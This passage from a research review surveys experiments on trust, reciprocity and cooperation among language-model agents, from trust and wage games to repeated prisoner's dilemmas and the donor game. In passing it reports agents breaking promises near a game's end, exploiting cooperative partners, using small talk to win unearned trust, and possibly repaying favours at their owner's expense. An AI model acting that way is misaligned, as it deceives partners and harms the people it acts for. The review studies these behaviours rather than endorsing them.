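Both players started with 12 points. The sender could pass on 0, 4, 8 or 12, which the researchers tripled, and the receiver could return any of the points it then held. The researchers entered the rules into each company's public chat page, corrected any misunderstandings, and had the model play against itself. Their human data came from an earlier experiment with 82 women.

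In single games, the models and the people both sent about half of their points. The models were more generous in what they returned, giving back between 23 and 32 per cent of the points they held, compared with 17 per cent for people. A receiver who starts with 12 points and is sent 8, tripled to 24, would hold 36. The receiver would then return about 6 points at the people's rate and between 8 and 12 at the models' rates.

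The researchers then had the same partners play six rounds. People sent and returned more, as one would expect when partners will play again, but Bard hardly changed. In the first round, ChatGPT-4 returned 51 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for people and only 17 to 21 per cent for Claude and Bard. In a third version, the researchers added a die roll after each round that could end the game early.

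The table shows how many percentage points more the receiver returned when the sender had passed on 10 percentage points more of its endowment.

| Receiver | Six rounds | Up to six rounds, with a die roll |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.2 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0.2 (not significant) | 1.1 |
| Claude | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bard | 0.3 | −1.5 |

In the six-round game, people rewarded trust more than three times as strongly as any of the models did. Bard's response changed direction when the researchers added the die. The models also did poorly as senders. When a receiver returned 10 points more, people sent about 14 points more in the next round, whereas Claude sent about 2 points less. Ou and colleagues concluded that the models' occasional signs of adaptation were probably random. By the tests at the start of this report, these models behaved more like unconditional givers than reciprocators.

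The models' generosity also depended heavily on the prompt. Claude returned nothing in either the single or the six-round game when asked to play as a selfish person. The three models returned 37 to 50 per cent in the single game when asked to play as an unselfish one. Changing the persona changed the results two to two and a half times as much as changing the model. By contrast, the more and less selfish women differed in how much they gave, but both groups adjusted to their partners almost equally. ChatGPT-4 with the unselfish persona came closest to human behaviour in the game with the die, where it returned 2.8 points more for every 10 extra points sent.

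Two problems limit these comparisons. Each conversation covered 30 single games or five longer ones, and the model chose for both sides, so it never faced an independent partner. The human sample was small and all female, and came from an experiment designed to study testosterone. Neither problem makes the models look more reciprocal, but using separate agents that each see only their own side would be a fairer test.

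### Trust between copies of the same model

In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) studied what makes one agent trust another. In July 2025 they paired separate agents running the same model, which was GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. In some runs, the two agents first exchanged three turns of friendly conversation. In others, the researchers inserted a ready-made conversation or told one agent in its instructions that the two had worked together for a long time.

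They then measured trust with a psychological questionnaire, with investment games like the one above, and by checking how easily one agent could change the other's opinion. The investment games used budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. Without any trust-building, the models invested the following shares:

| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 79% | 58% | 75% |
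| $1,000 | 79% | 42% | 65% |
| $100,000 | 71% | 33% | 75% |

Trust-building raised investment mainly for Gemini, which had the most room to increase. It had little effect on GPT-4o, and at high stakes it made DeepSeek invest less. All the trust-building methods made the models easier to persuade, even though the arguments stayed the same. Telling an agent that it was talking to another AI did not increase its trust, which is some evidence against the idea that models favour other AIs.

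The models' self-reported trust was a poor guide to their behaviour. Questionnaire scores had either little correlation with the behavioural measures or a strongly negative one. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*. They asked Llama and Gemma models which kinds of people would send more in a trust game, then had the same models play those people. The predictions often failed to match the play. A model's professed loyalty to a partner is therefore weak evidence that it will repay that partner.

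Buyl and colleagues mainly measured investing, so their experiment is better evidence about trust than about reciprocity. It does show that an agent could exploit its partner by using a few turns of small talk to increase the partner's trust, without having done anything for it. In a human friendship, trust usually rests on past favours.

### Three traders who could break their promises

A third experiment let agents build up a history with one another. *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (Wang, Zhang and Chen, 2025) tested the sociologist George Homans' propositions on three agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Homans described social life as a series of exchanges in which people weigh rewards against costs, repeat actions that were rewarded before, and become angry when they do not get what they expected.

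Each agent started with 5 units of each of three resources and received 15 more units of its own speciality every round. A single unit was worth 1, a pair of different resources 4, and a set of all three 9. An agent that kept its 15 new units would gain 15. If every agent instead gave 5 units to each of the other two, each would have five complete sets, worth 45. In each of ten rounds, the agents first negotiated and then simultaneously decided what to hand over. Their promises were not binding, but every agent saw afterwards who had kept them.

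The agents began with small trades and moved to larger ones. The median value exchanged was 3.83 in the opening phase and 6.00 in the middle of the game. Broken promises had consequences that increased with the size of the breach:

| Shortfall in delivery | Reduction in later exchange |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 33% |
| 5 to 10 | 65% |
| 10 to 15 | 97% |

This is a much clearer response to a partner's conduct than Ou and colleagues found. An agent that behaved badly lost its trading partners, and one that cheated a little lost less than one that cheated a lot.

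But the design explains part of this result. Wang and colleagues gave each agent an "affinity" score for each of the others, which rose after fair exchanges and fell after unfair ones or broken promises. They also told the agents to maximise the value of their resources. A falling score in the prompt gives an agent a reason to retaliate that people would have to come up with themselves. Removing the score while keeping the memory of past trades would show how much of the retaliation comes from the model.

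The closing rounds also suggest that the agents had cooperated out of self-interest more than a norm of returning favours. As the end approached, they broke more promises and put their own gain ahead of the relationship, whereas a reciprocator would still deliver to a partner who had always delivered. People often behave selfishly at the end of a repeated game too. When the researchers extended the game by ten rounds, the agents gradually resumed trading.

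Agents told to put their own gain first more often delivered less than they had promised, and they ended with resources worth 300 on average, compared with 343 for agents told to seek mutual benefit.

### What counts as a wage for a model

In trading and trust games, both sides exchange the same kind of thing. In Akerlof's theory, employers give money and workers give work, and it is less clear what either means for a language model. A model could play the laboratory version of the labour game unchanged, by reading a wage and choosing a number for its effort. But the number would not represent any actual work, and the points would buy nothing outside the game.

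In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight real tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, decoding letters and counting the zeros in a table. One prompt promised $0.50 for each correct answer, and another stated that there would be no payment. Two more repeated these conditions but told the model it was a human participant. A neutral prompt mentioned neither money nor people.

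Average accuracy was 68.1 per cent without pay and 68.6 per cent with it. With the human role it was 68.6 per cent with or without pay, and with the neutral prompt it was 68.5 per cent. None of the differences was significant. Belotti and colleagues conclude that a model has no "effort margin" because its architecture fixes the computation for each query, so it always operates at maximum effort.

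The accuracy result is solid, but the explanation for it is overstated. Reasoning models can use more computation by writing a longer chain of thought. The researchers set reasoning effort to "high" wherever they could adjust it and capped every response at 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which left the models less room to vary their effort. Accuracy is also a crude measure of effort. The models already scored 100 per cent on addition, so trying harder could not have helped, and their 25 per cent score on Sudoku was probably limited mainly by ability.

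The promised fifty cents per correct answer was also a piece rate, which rewards the worker only for results, rather than a gift in Akerlof's sense. Gneezy and List raised the hourly wage before the work began and paid it whatever the students did. A selfish worker responds to a piece rate but not to a gift. The experiment therefore shows that models ignore an incentive they cannot collect, but not how they would respond to an unconditional benefit.

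A benefit given to an agent would have to be useful in that agent's own task. For example, an employer agent could transfer part of its search or computing budget to a worker agent before the work starts. Effort would then be the tokens and searches the worker uses on the employer's task instead of its own, including any used to check the answer a second time. The worker needs a task of its own, because otherwise it gives up nothing by working hard.

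A larger budget would let the worker agent do more for everyone even if it were not reciprocating, so the experimenter would need a comparison in which the same budget arrives by chance. If the worker spends more on the employer's task only when the employer chose to be generous, it is repaying a gift. The run should also last long enough to show whether the response fades, as it did in the library experiment. If each task used a fresh copy of the model, that copy would not remember receiving a wage or have time to get used to it.

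### How generous people want a model to be

An agent may give away resources that belong to its owner. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked what people consider appropriate in such cases. They showed 1,153 people in the UK every way of dividing £10 in a dictator game. Half read that a person had chosen the division, and half that a person had left the choice to a language model. Participants rated each division from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate) and earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, which encouraged them to report the shared norm and not just their own opinion.

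Both groups considered an equal split the most appropriate, but they rated the model's decision lower than a person's in eight of the eleven divisions. The gap was largest, at 0.21, when the recipient got £4, and almost as large, at 0.20, for the equal split. This suggests people objected at least partly to the delegation, not only to stinginess. The gap disappeared for very generous divisions. Nearly twice as many people thought giving away the whole £10 was most appropriate for a model as for a person.

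Models' actual offers vary far more than this norm would allow. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), six models proposed divisions in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. People typically offer 40 to 50 per cent. GPT-5 mini offered 7.5 per cent on average, and the small Llama 3.2 offered 68 per cent. The larger Llama 3.3 offered another AI an estimated 92 per cent of $10 when playing for itself, but only about 20 per cent when advising a person. The models had no favour to return, so their offers reflect generosity or a guess about what the other side would accept. The results also show that a model's generosity with its own imaginary money is a poor guide to how it will handle a user's money.

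An agent acting for someone else may also return favours at that person's expense. For example, if a supplier's agent gives a buyer's agent a discount, the buyer's agent might repay it by accepting a worse price next time, which the buyer would pay. Whether the buyer would approve depends on whether the relationship is worth keeping, and neither study covered that.

Niszczota and Antoniou studied enforcement in a second experiment, in which 1,505 people in the United States judged how appropriate it was to reject various offers in the ultimatum game. Rejecting a low offer is a form of costly punishment. Participants found it no less appropriate for a model to reject an offer than for a person. They found it more appropriate for a person to reject a model's offer than another person's, but only when the offer gave the responder more than half. For low offers, it made no significant difference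 whether the proposer was a model or a person.

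## Repeated prisoner's dilemmas between language models

The repeated prisoner's dilemma tests direct reciprocity more simply than wage or trust games do, because a player can immediately return help or harm in kind. Researchers began running it with language models in 2023.

### Early models forgave too much or too little

Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, gave GPT-3.5 one of 15 opening prompts, most of which described a character such as a selfless philanthropist or a ruthless equities trader. The model then played six rounds against a simple program that always cooperated, always defected or played tit-for-tat. A conditional cooperator would cooperate much more with a partner that always cooperated than with one that always defected. The characters changed how often GPT-3.5 cooperated, but Phelps and Russell found only some evidence that it adjusted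 to its partner, mainly when its character was cooperative.

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested three models over 100 rounds against partners that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 did not retaliate even when the partner cooperated less than 30 per cent of the time. Llama 3 was much stricter and cooperated readily only with a partner that always cooperated.

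GPT-4 played an even stricter strategy in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025). Each player earned 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator 0. Against a program that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in all the others, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the remaining nine.

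GPT-4's continued defection after its partner defects once looks like a grudge, but it was also profitable. Defecting for nine rounds against a partner that keeps cooperating earns 90 points, compared with 72 for cooperating, but reduces the pair's total from 144 to 90. When GPT-4 was told in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which is closer to exploitation than to retaliation. When it was told that other players sometimes make mistakes, it started cooperating again, as people do when told the same. Renaming the options, changing the currency and using two different cover stories made little difference.

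### Inferring a strategy from fifty answers

A recorded game shows only the situations that came up, so if both players cooperate throughout, it doesn't show how either would have responded to a defection. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, therefore asked the models about each situation directly. They called the options L and R, used Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, told the model what had happened in the previous round, and asked for its next choice. They asked each question 50 times. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

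| Model | First round | Both had cooperated | Only the partner had defected | Only the model had defected | Both had defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |
| *Tit-for-tat* | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Dividing each row by 50 gives five probabilities of cooperating, which together define a strategy. GPT-4o's row is "grim trigger", which cooperates until either player defects and then always defects. Claude's is "Forgiver", which differs from tit-for-tat only in cooperating again after both players have defected. Gemini's is closest to win-stay, lose-shift, and Llama's is closest to generous tit-for-tat.

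The rows also show how much a model's choice depends on its partner's last move. After the partner cooperated, Llama cooperated in 99 of 100 answers (50 + 49). After the partner defected, it cooperated in 41 of 100 (13 + 28), a difference of 58 percentage points. The second column below gives the same calculation for the model's own last move.

The third column shows what happens when two players with the same strategy are cooperating and one of them defects by accident. With GPT-5's strategy, the injured player always defects in the next round. The other player cooperates 54 per cent of the time, in which case it becomes the injured player and the cycle repeats. Otherwise both defect, and in the following round both cooperate. On average, they take 3.2 rounds to return to mutual cooperation.

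| Strategy | Effect of partner's last move (points) | Effect of own last move (points) | Rounds to recover from one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | −50 | Never |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 28 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | Never |
| GPT-5 | 27 | −27 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 58 | −14 | 3.9 |
| *Tit-for-tat* | 100 | 0 | Never |

"Never" is a slight exaggeration, because a model that gave the same answer 50 times might occasionally give a different one. The two failures also reduce earnings by different amounts. Two GPT-4o players would defect for the rest of the game and earn 1 each per round, while two Claude players would take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5, not far below the 3 they earned before.

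Claude's strategy has a different weakness. Against a partner that always defects, it cooperates every other round, so the partner earns 5 and 1 alternately. The partner averages 3, the same as it would earn by cooperating, while Claude averages 0.5. If the game may end after any round, the defector does slightly better than a cooperator because it earns the 5 before the 1. A strategy is an equilibrium here if no partner can gain by departing from cooperation. This is why Pal and colleagues found that all five strategies were equilibria in an endless game, but only GPT-4o's and Llama's were when each round had a 1 per cent chance of being the last. Claude's strategy still won 12 of 15 tournaments among the five models, where it met few habitual defectors.

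The prompt already described the final reward as the total number of points, but adding "Maximize your own number of points" still changed some of these strategies. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o went from cooperating in most or all opening rounds to cooperating in none, while GPT-5 and Llama still cooperated in all 50. For the first three, the reciprocity in the table therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

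### Letting the strategies compete

People who deploy agents will probably copy the ones that do well, so a strategy's success matters as well as its character. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, simulated this selection with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had the models write whole strategies because earlier work had found that models choosing one move at a time missed simple patterns, such as a partner copying them. A written strategy also lets a user inspect an agent before releasing it. The experiment had five steps:

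1. The model describes a strategy in words, after an instruction to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. The researchers collect 25 strategies of each kind.
2. GPT-4o turns every description into a Python program, whichever model wrote it, so that differences in coding skill do not affect the result.
3. The programs play one another for 1,000 rounds. In some runs, each move has a 10 per cent chance of flipping to its opposite.
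4. Twelve players form a population. Each has one of the three attitudes and draws a random program of that kind for every match.
5. After everyone has played everyone, the simulation picks one player with a probability proportional to its payoff and copies it over another picked at random. It repeats this until all twelve players share an attitude.

If attitude had no effect on payoffs, each attitude would take over in a share of runs equal to its share of the starting population. Aggressive players would take over in a third of runs if four of the twelve starting players were aggressive, and in two-thirds if eight were.

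GPT-4o's payoffs show why the starting mix matters. Its aggressive strategies averaged 1.81 per round against each other, 2.09 against cooperative ones and 2.26 against neutral ones. Its cooperative strategies averaged 1.55 against aggressive ones, 3.00 against each other and 2.99 against neutral ones. With four players of each kind, one aggressive player's average payoffs against its eleven opponents add up to

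3 × 1.81 + 4 × 2.09 + 4 × 2.26 = 22.8

and a cooperative player's to

4 × 1.55 + 3 × 3.00 + 4 × 2.99 = 27.2

With eight aggressive players, both totals are 21.4, because the cooperative players now have too few cooperative partners to make up for their losses. Consistent with this arithmetic, aggression took over in 14 per cent of simulation runs from the equal start and 66 per cent from the aggressive one, almost exactly its starting share. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose aggressive strategies earned less, the figures were 4 and 36 per cent.

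Aggressive strategies did badly largely because their opponents retaliated. Most of the cooperative and neutral strategies opened with cooperation and then played something like tit-for-tat. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies cooperated in almost every round with one another, but in only 37 per cent of rounds with aggressive opponents.

### The same test on newer models

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. Both studies used three styles of prompt. The plain prompt described the game openly. The disguised prompt presented it as, for example, a trade negotiation, then asked the model to adapt its plan to the game. In the third style, the model criticised its own plain-prompt strategy and rewrote it. For games without accidental moves, the table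 gives the percentage of runs in which aggressive players took over.

| Model | Equal start: plain / disguised / self-critique | Aggressive majority: plain / disguised / self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 / 5 / 23 | 12 / 32 / 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 / 24 / 21 | 24 / 65 / 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 / 19 / 27 | 36 / 60 / 62 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 / 12 / 4 | 22 / 46 / 28 |
| *If attitude had no effect* | 33 | 67 |

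All four models kept a cooperative bias, meaning that aggressive players always won less often than their starting share would predict. When the three groups started with equal shares, cooperative players won the most runs in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutral players narrowly led in the other two. The strongest result was for GPT-5.4 Mini, where cooperative players took over in 70 per cent of runs after self-critique.

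Prompt style mattered as much as the choice of model. Self-critique helped aggressive strategies do better in every model, partly by making them less aggressive. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned 1.00 per round against each other under the plain prompt and 2.43 after self-critique, a score they could reach only by cooperating much of the time. A takeover by these strategies would therefore be far less harmful than one would expect from the label "aggressive".

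Accidental moves also increased aggression's share of takeovers from the equal start in all twelve combinations, and aggression won between 52 and 77 per cent of runs that started with an aggressive majority. As the recovery times above suggest, accidents easily draw strategies into feuds if they retaliate against every defection.

The term "cooperative bias" overstates this result, because the models wrote aggressive strategies when asked to, and the simulation measured how well those strategies did. The neutral strategies are better evidence of a bias, since they cooperated with one another in at least 88 per cent of rounds under the plain prompt, although nobody had asked for cooperation. Differences between companies are also hard to interpret. Zúñiga Bolívar had each company's own model write the code, so a poor result may come from poor programming. The two Gemini models also differed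 considerably from each other.

Models rank differently when they play the games directly. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent over four generations, while Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. GPT-5.4 Mini's success in the evolutionary test is therefore a poor guide to how OpenAI's models play unprompted. A model that can write a good cooperative strategy on request may not use that skill in its own play.

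### The same game in different units

In game theory, multiplying every payoff by ten does not change which strategies are best. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh et al., 2026) tested whether language models also play the same way when payoffs are scaled. Five models each played ten-round games against themselves, for a total of 10,000 games, with payoffs at ten scales from one hundredth to one thousand times the original. The prompts were in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic, and told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish.

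The last two columns show how many percentage points more often a model cooperated when told it was cooperative than when told it was selfish. "Smallest" means the two lowest scales, where no number in the prompt exceeded 1.

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across scales | Effect of "cooperative", smallest payoffs | Effect of "cooperative", larger payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37–45% | −22 | +21 |
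| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44–68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68–87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40–49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27–91% | −44 | −30 |

Every model's behavior changed with the scale, and Grok went from mostly defecting to almost always cooperating. The models did not all move in the same direction, so much of the change canceled out in the average across all five. Most of the change occurred at or below the original scale. Within every model, the size of the change also differed about twofold between languages, and it was largest in English for four of the five.

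The persona results are stranger. A model that cooperates more when told to be selfish may have mistaken the game's penalties for rewards. The prompt described prison-style penalties that players were supposed to keep low: 2 each if both chose option B, 6 each if both chose A, and 0 for choosing A against 10 for choosing B if they differed. If these numbers were rewards, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but with the options swapped. A selfish player would choose B, which the researchers counted as cooperation, and a cooperative one would choose A. The Arabic and Chinese prompts encouraged this mistake by asking the model to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues checked that their program scored the options correctly, but not that the models had understood them. They also suggest other causes, such as the unusual way models process fractions.

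A cooperation rate measured at one scale and in one language is weak evidence about a model's general conduct. The models' moves in these games also do not look much like tit-for-tat. In all five models, the player's own previous move predicted its next move better than the partner's previous move did, and Qwen was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* reports a similar pattern among networked agents, which responded less to their neighbours than people do and often fell into self-generated two-round cycles.

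Pal and colleagues' models responded more to their partners, as the second table showed. But the models answered isolated questions about one previous round, with no persona and no announced end. In an actual game, a model also reads its own earlier choices in the prompt and may continue their pattern.

### Are the models reciting the textbook?

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is one of the most written-about games in the social sciences, so models may only be reproducing famous strategies from their training text. If so, the results show what the literature recommends and little about how the models would treat a partner elsewhere. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* reports that models matched the best of 240 classic strategies in a tournament, but such a score does not rule out memorisation, because a model that had memorised those strategies should do well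 against them.

Disguising the prisoner's dilemma does little to stop models from applying the game theory they have already learned. Willis and colleagues found that their models still produced game-theoretic strategies when the prompt described trade talks and avoided all technical language. Pal and colleagues replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect" with L and R but kept the best-known payoffs in the field. A cover story can still change the outcome. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, Lorè and Heydari (2024) had GPT-4 play a single round. It defected in business settings but cooperated when the story was about two friends, arguing in one such game that a one-time choice would show what the friendship was worth. A model that was only reciting game theory would have defected in both settings, because that is the textbook answer for a single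 round.

Changing the payoffs is a better test of whether a model has memorised a strategy, because a memorised strategy should stay the same when the incentives change. In a second experiment, Pal and colleagues fixed the benefit of cooperation at 10 and raised its cost from 0 to 10. Under the rule w > c/b, cooperation requires a more than 10 per cent chance of meeting again when the cost is 1, and more than 90 per cent when it is 9. As the cost rose from 1 to 9, GPT-5 went from cooperating after mutual defection in 49 of 50 answers to doing so in 24, and Gemini went from opening with cooperation in 46 answers to doing so in 5. Claude gave identical answers at every cost from 0 to 9.

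The researchers also varied the chance that the game would end after each round. When this chance rose from 1 to 50 per cent, the number of answers in which GPT-5 chose to cooperate after exploiting its partner fell from 43 in 50 to 9. Gemini also became more suspicious. Claude's answers again did not change, although at 50 per cent a partner can expect 7.3 points from always defecting against it, compared with 6 from cooperating.

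In a third test, the models considered the last two rounds, a situation on which much less has been published. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still produced stable strategies that fully cooperated with a copy of themselves, but Gemini and Llama did not. Only Claude consistently defected after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before.

Recitation describes Claude Sonnet 4 well in the one-round version, where it gave one well-known strategy almost regardless of the incentives. It describes GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro much less well. They could have learned from the same literature that cooperation should fall as its cost rises, but applying a general rule to new numbers is different from repeating a strategy. Han and colleagues' games also count against simple recitation, since nearly 95 per cent of those that most resembled tit-for-tat did not match it exactly.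 That is hardly evidence of reciprocity, however, because a player that changes its behaviour when the units change is responding to something other than its partner.

The final round is the most informative case because nobody can punish a defection there. When Pal and colleagues announced that a game would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 cooperated nine times and defected in the tenth against every opponent. The other four models cooperated to the end. Yet Claude and GPT-4o had always defected in a single-round game, which has the same payoffs and also no later round. The main difference is that a partner in round ten has already cooperated nine times. A reciprocator would keep cooperating with that partner, but so would a model that was merely continuing the pattern in its prompt.

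Affonso found a similar split among newer models. Anthropic's strongest models cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the final round, while Google's newest cooperated until the final round and then always defected, when they could no longer be punished. By Anagnou and Salge's test, the Google models were cooperating to avoid retaliation. It is unclear whether the Anthropic models were reciprocating or being unconditionally generous, because there is no comparison with a final round against a partner that had defected throughout.

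## The donor game: giving across generations of agents

Partners in the donor game usually do not meet again, so cooperation depends on indirect reciprocity. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether language model agents would develop it if successful agents could pass their strategies to newcomers.

Cultural evolution is change over time in what individuals learn from one another, such as customs, skills and norms. It requires that individuals differ, that they can pass traits on, and that some traits tend to spread more than others. Vallinder and Hughes meant their experiment as a simplified picture of how users and companies replace agents that do badly.

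### Twelve agents, twelve rounds, ten generations

Each society had twelve agents running the same model, and each agent started with 10 units. In every round the program paired the agents and made one agent in each pair the donor. The donor could give away any number of its units, and the recipient received twice that number. Donors became recipients in the next round. The prompt told the agents to maximise their own final units and explained that the best-performing half would survive. It did not say how many rounds there were, so an agent could not plan to keep everything in the last round.

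Before giving, a donor saw how many units the recipient (call it A) held and what share A had given away in the previous round. It also saw what A's partner in that round, B, had given in the round before, and what B's partner had given before that. Vallinder and Hughes wanted no two agents to meet twice, since that would allow direct reciprocity. But each agent had twelve meetings and only eleven possible partners, so some pairs must have met more than once. These repeat meetings probably made little difference, because the prompt did not list an agent's own past meetings.

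At the start, each agent wrote its strategy in one sentence, and the program repeated that sentence to it before every gift. The agents played the whole game twice because receiving in the final round is an advantage, and this gave each agent one turn at it. The six agents with the highest average score survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and were told to modify this advice into strategies of their own, and the next generation began. A run lasted ten generations.

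In the sample prompt that Vallinder and Hughes printed, the donor holds 74 units and the recipient 56. If the donor gives half, it keeps 37 and the recipient ends up with 56 + 2 × 37 = 130. The pair's total rises from 130 to 167, but the donor's own holding is cut in half. Gains of this kind compound over twelve rounds. If all agents gave the same share of their units in every round, they would finish with these averages:

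| Share given in every round | Average units at the end |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 75% | 3,483 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Final units therefore exaggerate differences in generosity. Agents that give 75 per cent are one and a half times as generous as agents that give 50 per cent, but they end up with almost nine times as many units.

### What the three models did

Vallinder and Hughes ran five societies each of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, an interview with both researchers, gives approximate final resources for each model. A shorter version of the paper, Vallinder and Hughes (2025), plots each run separately and reports how the share that agents donated changed in each model's best run.

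| Model | Final units | Top of the scale for single runs | Change in share given per generation, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3,000–5,000 | 6,000 | +4.35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | A few hundred | 600 | +1.23% |
| GPT-4o | Close to zero on the same graph | 40 | −1.65% |

By the calculation above, Claude's total corresponds to agents giving about three quarters of their units each time, Gemini's to about half, and GPT-4o's to a fifth or less. Even Claude's agents finished far below the maximum of 30,720.

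Runs of the same model also differed widely. Two of Claude's five societies never built up cooperation, so the range of 3,000 to 5,000 probably describes the other three better than it describes the average of all five. Several Gemini societies improved for a few generations and then declined sharply. GPT-4o was the most consistent, with a small decline in all five of its societies.

The first generation gave 44 and 47 per cent on average in the two Claude societies that failed, and 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that there is a threshold of initial generosity below which a society is bound to end in mutual defection. The pattern is suggestive, but even if early giving had no effect, the two failures would have the two least generous starts one time in ten.

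Changing the size of the benefit made little difference. With a multiplier of 1.5 or 3 instead of 2, cooperation still rose in Claude's societies, stayed roughly level in Gemini's and fell in GPT-4o's.

### Punishment that cost Gemini dearly

In a second version, donors could also spend x units to destroy 2x of the recipient's units. A donor that spends 5 units this way removes 10 from the recipient, so the society loses 15 in total.

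Gemini agents punished in 14.29 per cent of meetings, and their final resources dropped substantially. GPT-4o agents punished in 1.65 per cent, and their already low total changed little. Claude agents punished in only 0.06 per cent, yet their average resources rose, and more of their runs improved over the generations.

Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude can use punishment to raise its scores, but this is doubtful because punishment was so rare. A rate of 0.06 per cent over about 7,200 meetings in five runs is roughly four punishments, too few to have disciplined sixty agents per generation. The threat of punishment may have disciplined them, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them too. The higher scores may also be due to chance, because Claude's results varied so much from run to run without punishment.

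### How the strategies changed

The strategies grew longer over the generations, Claude's most of all. One of its first-generation agents planned to give 40 per cent in the first round and then the average of the three donations it could see, with a minimum of 10 per cent and a maximum of 70 per cent. A tenth-generation agent planned to start at 62 per cent. After that it would add together 76 per cent of A's donation, 19 per cent of B's, 5 per cent of C's and a further 19 percentage points, and give the total, up to a maximum of 89 per cent. It would give much less if A had given under 24 per cent.

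GPT-4o's strategies also acquired more rules, but the rules were less generous. One first-generation agent opened by donating 20 per cent. A tenth-generation agent opened with 6 per cent, added 7 points if anyone in the chain had given more than half, subtracted 4 if anyone had given less than a quarter, and never gave more than 42 per cent. Gemini's strategies stayed vague. They began with "a moderate donation" and later added phrases such as "a dynamic forgiveness factor".

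The sample prompt shows how far apart the first two models had moved. A had given 60 per cent, and B and C 50 per cent each. Claude's late rule gives

0.76 × 60 + 0.19 × 50 + 0.05 × 50 + 19 = 76.6 per cent

which is about 57 of the donor's 74 units. GPT-4o's late rule gives 13 per cent, or about 10 units, to the same recipient.

Not all the added detail was useful. Claude's late strategy called for higher donations in the last 14 per cent of rounds, although the agents did not know when the game would end, and it adjusted every donation by a random amount of up to 2 points. Another Claude strategy included a change after round 15, but the game lasted only 12 rounds. The instruction to modify earlier advice may have encouraged newcomers to add clauses whether or not they helped.

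### How takers get into a society of givers

Suppose eleven agents give 80 per cent of their units to any recipient and a twelfth never gives anything. The twelfth finishes with about 5,000 units on average and the others with about 2,200. The twelfth therefore survives, newcomers see its strategy and its high score, and some copy the strategy.

Now suppose the eleven give only 25 per cent to an agent whose last donation was zero. The taker finishes with about 1,800 units and the others with about 2,600, so the taker drops out. Donors who ignore the record have the same effect as donors who do not know it. If there are enough of them, the c/b condition for indirect reciprocity fails. As in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, such donors can spread unnoticed until a taker arrives.

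A record of A's last donation can also mislead the agent that checks it. If A gave nothing because B was a taker, A was protecting the group, but a simple record makes A look like a taker too. An agent that expects to lose its good reputation for refusing a taker may therefore give to the taker. Theorists have found eight rules for assigning good and bad reputations that can keep cooperation stable. Under all eight, an agent with a good reputation keeps it when it refuses to give to an agent with a bad one.

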